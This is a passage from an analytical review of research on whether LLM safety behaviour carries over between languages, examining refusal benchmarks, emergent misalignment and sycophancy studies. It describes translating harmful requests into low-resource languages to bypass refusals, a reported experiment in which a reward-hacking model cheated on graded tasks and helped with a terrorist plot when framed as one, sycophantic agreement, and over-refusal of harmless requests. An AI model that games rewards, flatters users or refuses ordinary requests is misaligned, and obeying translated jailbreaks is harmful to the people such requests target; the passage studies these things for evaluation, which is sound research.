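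Shin and Hwang's figures for English-only safety training can be used to calculate the share of unsafe answers that the training removed in each language.

| Test language | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe answers removed (%) | Qwen3 8B: unsafe answers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 91 |
| Korean | 69 | 38 |
| Bengali | 53 | 2 |
| Telugu | 34 | −2 |
| Swahili | 40 | −4 |

Misalignment in Tiny Aya, by contrast, spread to every language tested, including two with very little text. But the models differ, and Tiny Aya's makers designed it for many languages, so this might not mean that harmful habits spread further than good ones.

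Harmful behaviour also requires less of a model than refusal does. To refuse a harmful request in Hausa, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful. The questions used to detect emergent misalignment are mostly harmless, so a misaligned model needs only to understand the question and answer badly. Even if good and bad behaviour transferred between languages in the same way, we would expect the bad behaviour to show up in more languages.

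Harmful behaviour and refusal do resemble each other in one respect, the direction in which they transfer best. Yoo and colleagues cite Kim and Kang (2026), who report that internal directions for an "evil" character transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse. Ivanova found the same asymmetry for refusal in experiments with Tajik and Bashkir.

A preliminary study of dialects suggests that even a small change in language can reduce the spread of harmful behaviour. In *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, a model trained on bad medical advice in standard American English gave better-aligned answers, on average, to requests in African American English. When the training data paired good answers with one dialect and bad answers with the other, the model learned to treat dialect as a cue and became considerably more misaligned in the dialect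 paired with bad answers.

### The reply to the argument from symmetry

All of this is compatible with the value-generalization explanation. Emergent misalignment is itself a case of broad generalization, so a bad disposition may have spread to Yoruba, and a good one might spread just as widely. If so, the equal spread of good and bad behaviour would show that dispositions cross languages, as the explanation claims.

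There is decent evidence that broad dispositions are easy to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that learning to misbehave in general is a more stable and efficient solution. The same may be true of good behaviour. Astral Codex Ten reports that some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as good news because a modest number of good examples might teach a model to care about the good in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment in a misaligned model. This is weaker evidence that good dispositions are easy to learn, since the examples may only have returned the model to a character it already had.

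The reply is right that the harmful-habit test cannot refute value generalization. The Bayesian calculation depends on how often behaviour transfers *without* a value behind it, and a model with a bad value cannot be used to estimate that. Habits that nobody would call values are a better control, and several of these also transfer between languages. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that an internal direction for figurative language, computed in one language, could steer a model's writing in others. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that personality traits trained on English dialogue appeared in Korean and Chinese models. Transfer without a moral value behind it therefore seems common, at least between well-resourced languages, so refusal in another language is still weak evidence for generalized values.

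Misbehaviour does not always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. If misbehaviour can be limited to one kind of task, it might also be limited to one language.

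*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Geva, 2025) trained very small models from scratch on artificial multilingual data and found that they could transfer a fact from one language to another only when they had developed a unified representation of it. Whether they did so depended on how strongly facts correlated with the language they appeared in, and on how easily the model could identify that language. By analogy, a model that sees refusals almost only in English might learn to treat English as part of the reason to refuse, though this is speculative because the study concerned facts.

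### Characters formed in pretraining

The two explanations are compatible if fine-tuning mostly selects among characters that the model learned in pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a persona direction that helps cause emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil" form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after later training. On this view, good and bad dispositions both come from pretraining text, and safety training mainly strengthens the good ones and suppresses the bad ones.

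Whether a disposition carries over between languages would then depend on whether the model has the same characters in each. Yoo and colleagues tested this for the helpful assistant, the character that developers train a chatbot to adopt. In 31 languages, they computed the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's ordinary assistant state from states in which it plays other roles. Similarity to the English direction (1 means identical) averaged 0.85 in high-resource languages, 0.78 in medium-resource ones and 0.58 in low-resource ones, and ranged from 0.91 in Spanish to 0.38 in Swahili. Noise doesn't explain the Swahili figure, because two separate estimates of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.89.

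The assistant was also less distinct from other characters in languages with less text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data may depict assistants and AI systems differently across languages, or that later training may have covered the languages unevenly. They could not test either explanation because they did not have the training data.

If that picture is right, Chinese would be a good test case for Qwen3. The model almost certainly knows Chinese very well, yet its Chinese assistant direction had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. If harmful behaviour trained in English spread to Chinese as readily as to Spanish, the model's command of a language would seem to matter more than whether its assistant character is the same in that language. Much weaker transfer would suggest that the behaviour depends on a character the two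 languages only partly share.

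## Commercial models compared across 10 and 79 languages

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which researchers can retrain and examine from the inside. Outsiders can usually see only the answers of commercial models. In 2023, Yong's and Deng's teams both found that GPT-4 refused least reliably in languages with little text online. Two large studies from 2026 differ on whether commercial models still follow that pattern. A study of ten languages found that more than a third of the model configurations it tested were least safe in English, while a study of 79 languages found that translating a request into a low-resource language still often gets around refusals.

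Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, Deng's set of 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They ran most models at four settings that control how much answers vary between attempts, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million answers (61 × 3,150 × 10).

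GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale from 1, for directly usable harmful detail, to 5, for a clear refusal. The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe, so a refusal that added only general information passed. Most of the models tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for the same companies' flagship models.

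### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model can give an unsafe answer in Swahili because it refuses poorly in general, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or because something goes wrong in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are model configurations, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is

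*P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )*

where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ, the configuration's robustness, or how reliably it refuses overall
- δ, how much safer or less safe that configuration is in the language than its overall robustness suggests
- β, the hardness of the request, measured in English
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every request
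- τ, the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language, which the researchers call the cross-lingual safety gap
- α, how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so the model compares every other language with English.

Suppose a request is fairly easy to refuse, with β = −0.5 and the average α of 2.72. A configuration with the average robustness of 0.92 refuses it in English with probability σ(2.72 × 1.42), or 98 percent. Grok models running without a reasoning step had an average robustness of −0.36, which gives a refusal probability of 59 percent. If the request has a gap of τ = 1.5 in Javanese, and Javanese adds no other difficulty, the average configuration refuses it in Javanese 45 percent of the time.

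The terms correspond loosely to the explanations in the first section. If refusal depends mainly on how well pretraining linked a language to English, and developers pretrain on much the same web text, γ should rise as resource level falls while δ stays small. If refusal depends on each developer's safety data, δ should differ between developers.

But the data alone cannot fully separate the terms. Adding the same amount to γ and to every configuration's δ in that language leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the split rests on statistical assumptions. The same is true of γ and τ. To separate γ from τ, the researchers assumed that most gaps are near zero and picked 40 anchor requests that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages. In simulations, this choice of anchors worked well when translation made some requests harder and as many easier, but it did worse than choosing anchors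 at random when translation made half the requests harder and none easier.

### Least safe in English

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe answers, lowest to highest configuration (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2 to 6.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5 to 11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3 to 28.1 | 16 |
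| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9 to 3.0 | 4 |

GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 studies. Grok's eight configurations without reasoning showed the reverse, giving unsafe answers to 35.4 percent of requests in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. The eight with reasoning were much safer, but their rate was also higher in English, at 10.0 percent compared with 6.8 percent in Bengali.

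The count of 22 configurations out of 61 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because Grok's 16 configurations come from four models and DeepSeek's four come from one. When the researchers kept a single configuration of each model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. DeepSeek's overall rate of about 3 percent also leaves little room for large differences between languages.

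The researchers then repeated the test on a sample of XSafety, the machine-translated test set from *All Languages Matter*. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had dropped out. The reversal therefore occurs on both test sets, but not always in the same companies' models. XSafety replaces six of MultiJail's nine non-English languages, which may have removed some of those where GPT models did worst.

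Neuwinger's team found the same reversal in an open model, Llama 3.3.

### Why a model might refuse more often in Bengali

The simplest explanation would be that Grok did not understand the requests in low-resource languages. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label each answer as a genuine response or a sign that Grok had not understood, such as a request to translate the question.

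| Language | Unsafe answers, all 16 Grok configurations (%) | Signs of incomprehension (%) | Unsafe answers after the correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

Incomprehension averaged 2.2 percent over the three low-resource languages, and excluding it hardly changed the gap. But GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to count every refusal as genuine. If Grok refused a Javanese request because the text looked strange, without recognising any harm in it, the refusal would still count as understanding.

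Caution about unfamiliar text therefore remains a possible explanation. The researchers read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in low-resource languages, which is consistent with such caution. Testing this explanation would require harmless requests in the same languages, which MultiJail was not designed to include. The open models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused harmless requests more often in low-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost never complied with harmful requests in any language, but it also refused similar-looking harmless ones at a high rate in every language.

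Filters that block a request outright cannot explain much. Grok's interface blocked fewer than 1 percent of requests in each of the four languages, and more in English than in Swahili. That count would not include answers that a filter replaced with an ordinary-looking refusal.

Broader safety data could explain why some models now differ little between languages, but more safety data in Bengali would not make a model less safe in English. That would take a separate change, such as a developer training the model to refuse less, using mostly English examples, to make it more helpful. This training might have less effect in languages with weaker links to English, just as Shin and Hwang's English safety examples helped Llama much less in Swahili than in English. That would fit the shared-representation explanation, provided the model had already learned to refuse in Bengali. This account is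 a guess, because outsiders don't know what xAI trained Grok on.

An answer counts as unsafe only if it contains something usable, so a model that knows more and writes better in English will also give unsafe answers more often in English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of Indian languages, likewise suggests that models may seem more robust in low-resource languages partly because they write less well in them. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT models were scored the same way and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

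Zhang and colleagues also considered whether requests written in English work better in their original wording. They doubt this because all the models received the same requests, but only some families showed the reversal. They suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but they do not explain the mechanism.

Whatever the cause, Grok's results are a problem for the value-generalization explanation. English is almost certainly the language Grok understands best, so a general aversion to harm should show most clearly there. Grok's low robustness makes it plausible that it never learned much of an aversion, but then something else must explain why it refuses more often in Bengali.

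### How little the language alone predicts

The researchers also tested which facts best predict whether an answer will be safe. They held out a random fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. The table gives the AUC for telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.53 |
| Model configuration | 0.70 |
| Model configuration and language | 0.71 |
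| Request and language | 0.89 |
| All the terms except τ | 0.89 |
| All the terms | 0.94 |

Knowing only the language predicts refusal barely better than guessing, partly because model families with opposite patterns cancel each other out. But even knowing how each configuration does in each language adds just 0.01 to knowing the configuration alone. The request and the model matter far more than the language. For these models and languages, resource level is at best a weak predictor of refusal.

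Resource level does show up in how consistent the answers were. If a configuration answers a request unsafely in a share *p* of its ten attempts, its uncertainty is the entropy

*H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)*

which is zero when all ten attempts agree and highest when they split evenly. Average entropy was lowest in English and highest in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. That is what the toy model predicts if translation moves requests towards the threshold, where small random differences decide the outcome. Grok's English results show that low entropy need not mean safety, since a model can comply consistently.

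This inconsistency means that a test based on one answer per request can miss unsafe answers. A model that answers a request unsafely one time in ten will usually pass such a test, but someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Zhang and colleagues also found that configurations that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others. They used factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind many scores. On MultiJail, the main factor was more than seven times as strong as the next, but on XSafety it was only 3.3 times as strong, just above their cut-off of 3. They conclude that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. That would be consistent with models having learned a general value, but the analysis compares models and does not examine how each one works. It would give the same result if some companies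 collected more safety data on every topic.

### Mistranslated requests in MultiJail

The prompt-specific gap, τ, covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained. It was larger than the language's overall effect for 44 percent of the non-anchor requests in Javanese, 34 percent in Swahili, and between 17 and 27 percent in each of the other seven languages. Similar gaps appear in tests unrelated to safety. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48 percent of questions in a school-mathematics test and 32 percent in a general-knowledge exam differed significantly in difficulty between English and other languages. Swahili had the highest rate on the exam and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics test. When a request goes wrong only in Swahili, the cause may therefore be a weak grasp of Swahili more than a gap in safety training.

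Translation errors explain few of the gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translated requests. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11 percent were flawed, even though native speakers had made the translations. The average gap was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. But because most translations were good, their quality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the gaps.

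The few serious translation errors distorted the largest gaps, where Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and in Chinese, a question about drugging a person's drink became one about taking a sip of it. Models had less reason to refuse these versions.

These errors also weaken the researchers' conclusion that gaps are largest for physical harms such as theft, property crime and weapons, and smaller for abstract ones such as discrimination. The researchers connect this pattern to earlier evidence that physical concepts transfer less well between languages. The car question accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Without those seven, the average gap for theft among the 100 largest gaps falls from 4.0 to 2.1, about the same as for discrimination (2.2). The average for weapons is still higher, at 2.7,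 so the pattern may partly hold.

Some requests had large gaps even though their translations were perfect. Native speakers reviewed 30 of these and attributed 12 to a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American identity number or police agency. This is the reverse of the problem in the first section, where local harms had no English counterpart. A model with a general aversion to harm should still recognize that a request invades someone's privacy, whichever country's documents it concerns, but 12 cases are too few to draw conclusions from.

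GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English requests as mostly or entirely harmless, including one about preventing credit card fraud. A model that refuses such a request in Swahili counts as safer than one that answers it.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) evaluated ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests a model answered safely in English, it answered an average of 21.9 to 44.4 percent unsafely after translation, depending on the model.

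Fernando Migone presented this research for Welo Data, a division of Welocalize. According to MultiLingual's *Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages*, Welo Data provides multilingual data for training AI, so it stands to gain if developers conclude that they need more of it. This is a reason to look closely at the method, though it does not make the result wrong. The data probably date from 2025, since Welo Data (2025) announced a study of similar design in November of that year, with David Harper as lead author.

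Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes that study. The company used commercial machine translation, checked only a sample of the translations, and graded the answers automatically. It reports 210,000 model-prompt pairs, which works out to about 266 requests per model in each language.

Migone's measure is

*bypass rate = (safe in English and unsafe in L) / (safe in English)*

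Conditioning on a safe English answer removes requests that the model would have answered anyway, but it has two side effects that matter when comparing the results with Stanford's.

Random variation alone produces a bypass rate above zero. Suppose a model always refuses half the requests and answers the other half unsafely 30 percent of the time, whatever the language. Its unsafe rate is 15 percent in every language, yet its bypass rate is (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.85, or about 12 percent. Asking each question in English a second time would show how much of a bypass rate is noise.

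The bypass rate can also hide cases where a model is safer in another language than in English, because it ignores requests that the model refuses only after translation. Grok without reasoning was unsafe in 35.4 percent of cases in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. Its bypass rate in Bengali could still be as high as 18.8 / 64.6, or 29 percent, if all the unsafe Bengali answers came from requests it had handled safely in English. So a model that is much safer in Bengali than in English could fall within the range that Migone reports. The bypass rate is useful for security, since it measures whether someone who meets a refusal in English could get past it by translating, but the unsafe rate in each language is more informative about how refusal carries over.

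Welo Data (2026) reports that the risk was concentrated in some language families, naming Niger-Congo, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, and Nilo-Saharan. The ten models largely agreed on which families were worst, which would fit shared pretraining text as an explanation. Migone warns, however, that this shared ranking is confounded with breakdowns in the translations. All ten models received the same translations, so a language with many broken ones could look dangerous for every model. Translation systems also tend to be weakest in languages with little text, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

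Some models did worse than others in particular language families. Broken translations cannot easily explain this, since the inputs were identical. Migone reports that these differences were statistically significant and remained after every control. They point to something the developers did differently in pretraining or safety training.

The ranking of the models is much less reliable. Migone calculated the ranking with three versions of the conditioning that should all estimate the same thing, and nine of the ten models changed rank although their answers stayed the same. In the Stanford study, 43 percent of configurations shifted by ten or more places out of 61 when ranked by estimated robustness instead of unsafe rate.

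The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. MultiJail's three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are among the largest in that tier, while Migone's 78 languages include much smaller ones. A similar difference in language coverage separated Deng's results from Yong's in 2023.

### Newer models, fewer languages

Some newer and larger models appear in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scores safety from 0 to 1 with 670 prompts in each of four languages. Its multilingual score includes English, which makes the gap between English and the other languages look smaller. The last column removes English from that score, which is possible because each language has the same number of prompts.

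| Model | English | All four languages | The three other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no mistakes in any language, so this test is too easy to reveal a gap between languages in these models, if one exists. DeepSeek was again slightly safer outside English. Grok 4.3, which is newer than the Grok models in the Stanford study, showed no difference. Four languages are too few to draw conclusions about the effect of resource level.

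Speech models can be less safe in some languages than in English even when those languages have plenty of text online. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models with spoken requests in five languages and found unsafe answers to 5.1 percent of requests in English and 10.0 percent in the other languages. Most of the difference came from open models. Voxtral gave unsafe answers to 28 percent of requests in Spanish and French, about 15 points more than in English, while no proprietary model exceeded 3.1 percent overall. Because text is plentiful in Spanish and French, Voxtral's gap more likely comes from differences in how much speech data or safety training it had in each language.

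All of these comparisons rely on a language model to grade answers, which is riskier outside English. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes joint testing by government bodies, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The automated judges' grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. In the Stanford study, two of the authors checked 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2's grades on 93 and 97 percent of them. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.96 out of 1 in English but 0.73 to 0.74 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. The authors read most of the non-English answers through Google Translate.

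### Resource tiers and small samples

*Minionese* measured refusal in 18 languages, sorted into four resource tiers, and found a sharp change between the second and third tiers in all three open models it tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B). The agreement among the models is some of the better evidence that resource level still matters at the low end. A steady loss of signal can produce a steep drop in refusals, although the toy model led us to expect a gradual decline. In the bell-curve example from the section on recognising harm, the refusal rate falls from 98 percent to 84, then 50, then 16 as the average score of harmful requests drops two points at a time.

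Minionese filtered out incoherent answers by checking only the language, characters and length of each answer, so an irrelevant answer in good Amharic would pass. The paper's claim that the differences reflect genuine safety failures is therefore too confident.

Some claims about resource level rest on much less. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages. Faruna reports that refusal fell in line with each language's presence in training data, and summarises the loss with a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, which LSR defines as

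*drift = 1 − (refusal rate in L / refusal rate in English)*

| Language | Refusal rate (%) | Drift as reported | Drift by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The reported values are the English rate minus the other language's rate. The rates are rounded, since no whole number of refusals out of 14 gives 90 or 55 percent. Yoruba's rate corresponds to about eight refusals and Igala's to about five. If the model were equally likely to refuse in both languages, a difference of three or more refusals would arise by chance about 45 percent of the time.

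A more basic flaw in the comparison with English is that the English requests were blunt, while the others put the same aim in a cultural or historical framing, so LSR cannot separate the effect of language from that of framing. It also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", and Faruna acknowledges that a refusal in Yoruba without such phrases would count as compliance. Such errors could account for much of the drop.

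Faruna judged each language's presence in training data mostly by whether it appears in well-known language-technology benchmarks, rather than by counting text. Yoruba ranked highest, Igbo and Hausa were in the middle, and Igala ranked lowest. A random ordering of the four languages would be consistent with this ranking one time in twelve.

By contrast, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier Google model, gave harmful answers slightly less often in Yoruba than in English (by 7 percentage points) and about as often in Nigerian Pidgin as in English. The two studies used different requests and graders, and it is hard to tell from either alone whether Gemini refuses harmful requests as reliably in Yoruba as in English.

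Small studies like LSR can still shape policy arguments. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) cites a 2026 benchmark of West African languages, apparently LSR, as a sign that safety mechanisms do not reliably transfer across languages.

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) describes a public benchmark that makes a better test possible. Its 307 contributors wrote the tests for African languages. The reported percentages imply roughly 900 tests in Hausa, 600 in Yoruba, 400 in Igbo and 270 in Zulu. The benchmark's makers published no results for any model. To compare these languages with English, researchers would need to write English versions with the same framing and have speakers of each language grade the answers.

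## Behaviour other than refusal, compared across languages

Refusing a translated request is weak evidence that a model holds a value, because it can refuse with a single stock sentence, as gpt-oss-20b mostly did. A person who is averse to harm would also hesitate to endorse a friend's dangerous plan, and would judge a betrayal much the same whether they heard about it in English or Hindi. If a model has a general aversion to harm, these behaviours should carry over to a new language along with refusal.

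Shared representations could also transfer important behaviour across languages, but they would transfer trivial behaviour just as well. The most informative comparisons therefore test both kinds of behaviour in the same languages.

### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures it in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each prompt states an opinion and invites the model to agree. Of the 33 topics, 4 are safety-critical (such as illegal activity and drug use), 12 are controversial, and 17 are neutral (such as diet and entertainment). In one example, a user who plans to evade taxes asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

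The models did not write any answers. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one answer that agreed and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated how probable each was according to the model:

*S = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) / n*

where *P₁* to *Pₙ* are the probabilities of the answer's *n* tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring worse than short ones. A model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer has the higher *S*. With this method, nobody has to grade garbled text in languages that the model writes badly.

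| Model | 19 high-resource languages: agreed (%) | 14 low-resource languages: agreed (%) | 5 "zero-shot" languages: agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The researchers consider the "zero-shot" languages (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia) virtually absent from instruction-tuning data. All six models agreed more often in these than in high-resource languages. The paper claims the same for low-resource languages, but there Gemma 3 agreed about as often as in high-resource languages, and Sarvam-M slightly less often. Sarvam-M's developer built it for Indian languages, and 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. Coverage of a language evidently helps, but Sarvam-M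 had both a specialised vocabulary and specialised training data, so it is unclear which made the difference.

The larger problem is that a model choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. Suppose a model understands a share *u* of the prompts in a language, agrees with those at its high-resource rate *s*, and guesses on the rest. Its sycophancy rate would be

*u × s + (1 − u) × 50 percent*

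Qwen2.5 would reach its zero-shot rate of 45.2 percent if it understood about 20 percent of the prompts, without being any more willing to agree with users. Llama would reach its rate in the same way if it understood 57 percent.

Shah and colleagues report that several models agreed with more than 70 percent of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Guessing alone cannot explain rates above 50 percent. But the agreeing answers in the paper's examples repeat much of the user's wording, and a model with a poor grasp of a language may assign higher probability to repeated words. Scoring the same pairs of answers after unrelated prompts could have tested this explanation.

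Shah and colleagues put more weight on a comparison between topics. From high-resource to zero-shot languages, agreement rose about as much on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones, by 19.8 and 18.2 points respectively for Qwen2.5 and 28.8 and 29.0 for Mistral. They conclude that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most. This looks like evidence against the value-generalization explanation, since an aversion to harm should reduce agreement most when the user could get hurt. But we would expect the same result if the models understood little Khmer, because they could not tell which topics were dangerous. The low-resource languages would make a fairer test because the models know them better, but the breakdown by topic covers only the zero-shot ones.

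Shah and colleagues attribute much of the effect to tokenizers, which split words into pieces. In Mistral and Qwen2.5, languages whose words break into more pieces had higher sycophancy rates. This is a correlation across languages, though the paper treats it as causal evidence. The measure also counts words by the spaces between them. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not normally put spaces between words, so the pieces-per-word figures for these three of the five zero-shot languages are probably inflated. The paper also reports that a regression fits much better when it includes language family and script, but 13 of the 38 languages are the only ones in their script, so a separate term for each script can fit them exactly.

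Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 also refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, so the two behaviours seem to weaken together. This does little to show whether shared pretraining or generalized values is the explanation, because poor comprehension could weaken both behaviours.

Comparing answers between languages also requires an estimate of random variation. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes counting the prompts on which a model agrees in exactly one of six languages. A model that agreed at random with 20 percent of prompts in each language would agree in exactly one language on 39 percent of prompts (6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵), even though language had no effect on its answers. Questions with a known answer are easier to interpret, since researchers can first check whether the model answers them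 correctly when the user offers no opinion. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses factual multiple-choice questions, which allow this check.

### Korean language and Korean setting

A translated request usually keeps its American agencies, places and people. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied the language and the setting separately in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, collected 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety. Of these, 565 had no local references, and the models received them in English and Korean. The other 670 came in four versions, combining English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. For the Korean setting, native Korean speakers replaced American institutions and locations with comparable Korean ones and kept the harmful aim.

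Each request had its own checklist of up to seven kinds of harmful content. An answer scored zero if it was a refusal, and otherwise received the share of the checklist it met, with more dangerous items counting for more. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the two effects are

*language effect = score in English − score in Korean*

*setting effect = score with a US setting − score with a Korean setting*

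The language effect uses requests without local references, and the setting effect uses requests with them, averaged over the English and Korean versions. Positive values mean that answers were less harmful in Korean or with a Korean setting. Across 14 models, the language effect averaged about 10 points and the setting effect about 4. The language effect was positive for 12 of the 14 models.

This is the opposite of what the 2023 studies found for translated requests, and the wording of the requests explains part of the difference. Most requests used manipulative framing that testers had refined against American models, and translation may have made it less effective. When Lee and colleagues removed the framing, the average difference between English and Korean almost vanished, but the five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean,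 while the five general-purpose open models complied 6.0 points more often. Results for the four Korean-made models were mixed.

Greater caution in Korean also played a part. Each harmful request had an innocent counterpart with similar keywords, and some models refused the innocent requests up to about twice as often in Korean. Refusals were only part of the cause, because 12 models also gave less harmful content in Korean when they did answer. Lee and colleagues interpret this as reduced harm, not just more refusals, but a model that writes less expertly in Korean would produce the same result, as with Grok's English and Bengali answers.

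The setting effect is more direct evidence about values, since a general aversion to harm should apply equally to American and Korean targets. The effect may instead arise because a model knows less about Korean institutions and so has less to reveal. That seems unlikely for K-EXAONE, a Korean-made model with the largest setting effect, at 12 points. Its developer may have put more safety work into Korean subjects, which would fit the direct-coverage explanation, but this is a guess.

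For two Korean-made models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of switching to Korean was about 7 points smaller when the setting was also Korean. For the other 12 models, the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A test that only translates requests would therefore have overstated how much Korean changes the answers of K-EXAONE and Kanana 2 in a Korean setting.

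Replacing the names does not create harms unknown in English, and neither do the localized questions in African languages that Oppong and colleagues used. *ROK-FORTRESS* also covers only one language pair, and Korean has far more text online than most of the languages where refusal fails.

### Moral judgements in different languages

Questions about right and wrong test something closer to a value than sycophancy and harmful answers do, since those both depend on how willing a model is to go along with a user. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) translated dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes into 107 languages. The car must hit one of two groups, which differ in species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. The paper compared the choices of 19 models with about 40 million human answers from an earlier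 online experiment.

For each of the six differences they calculated how often a model spared the default group, such as humans over pets or the young over the old. Misalignment is the distance between the model's six shares, *p*, and people's, *q*:

*misalignment = √[ (p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p₆ − q₆)² ]*

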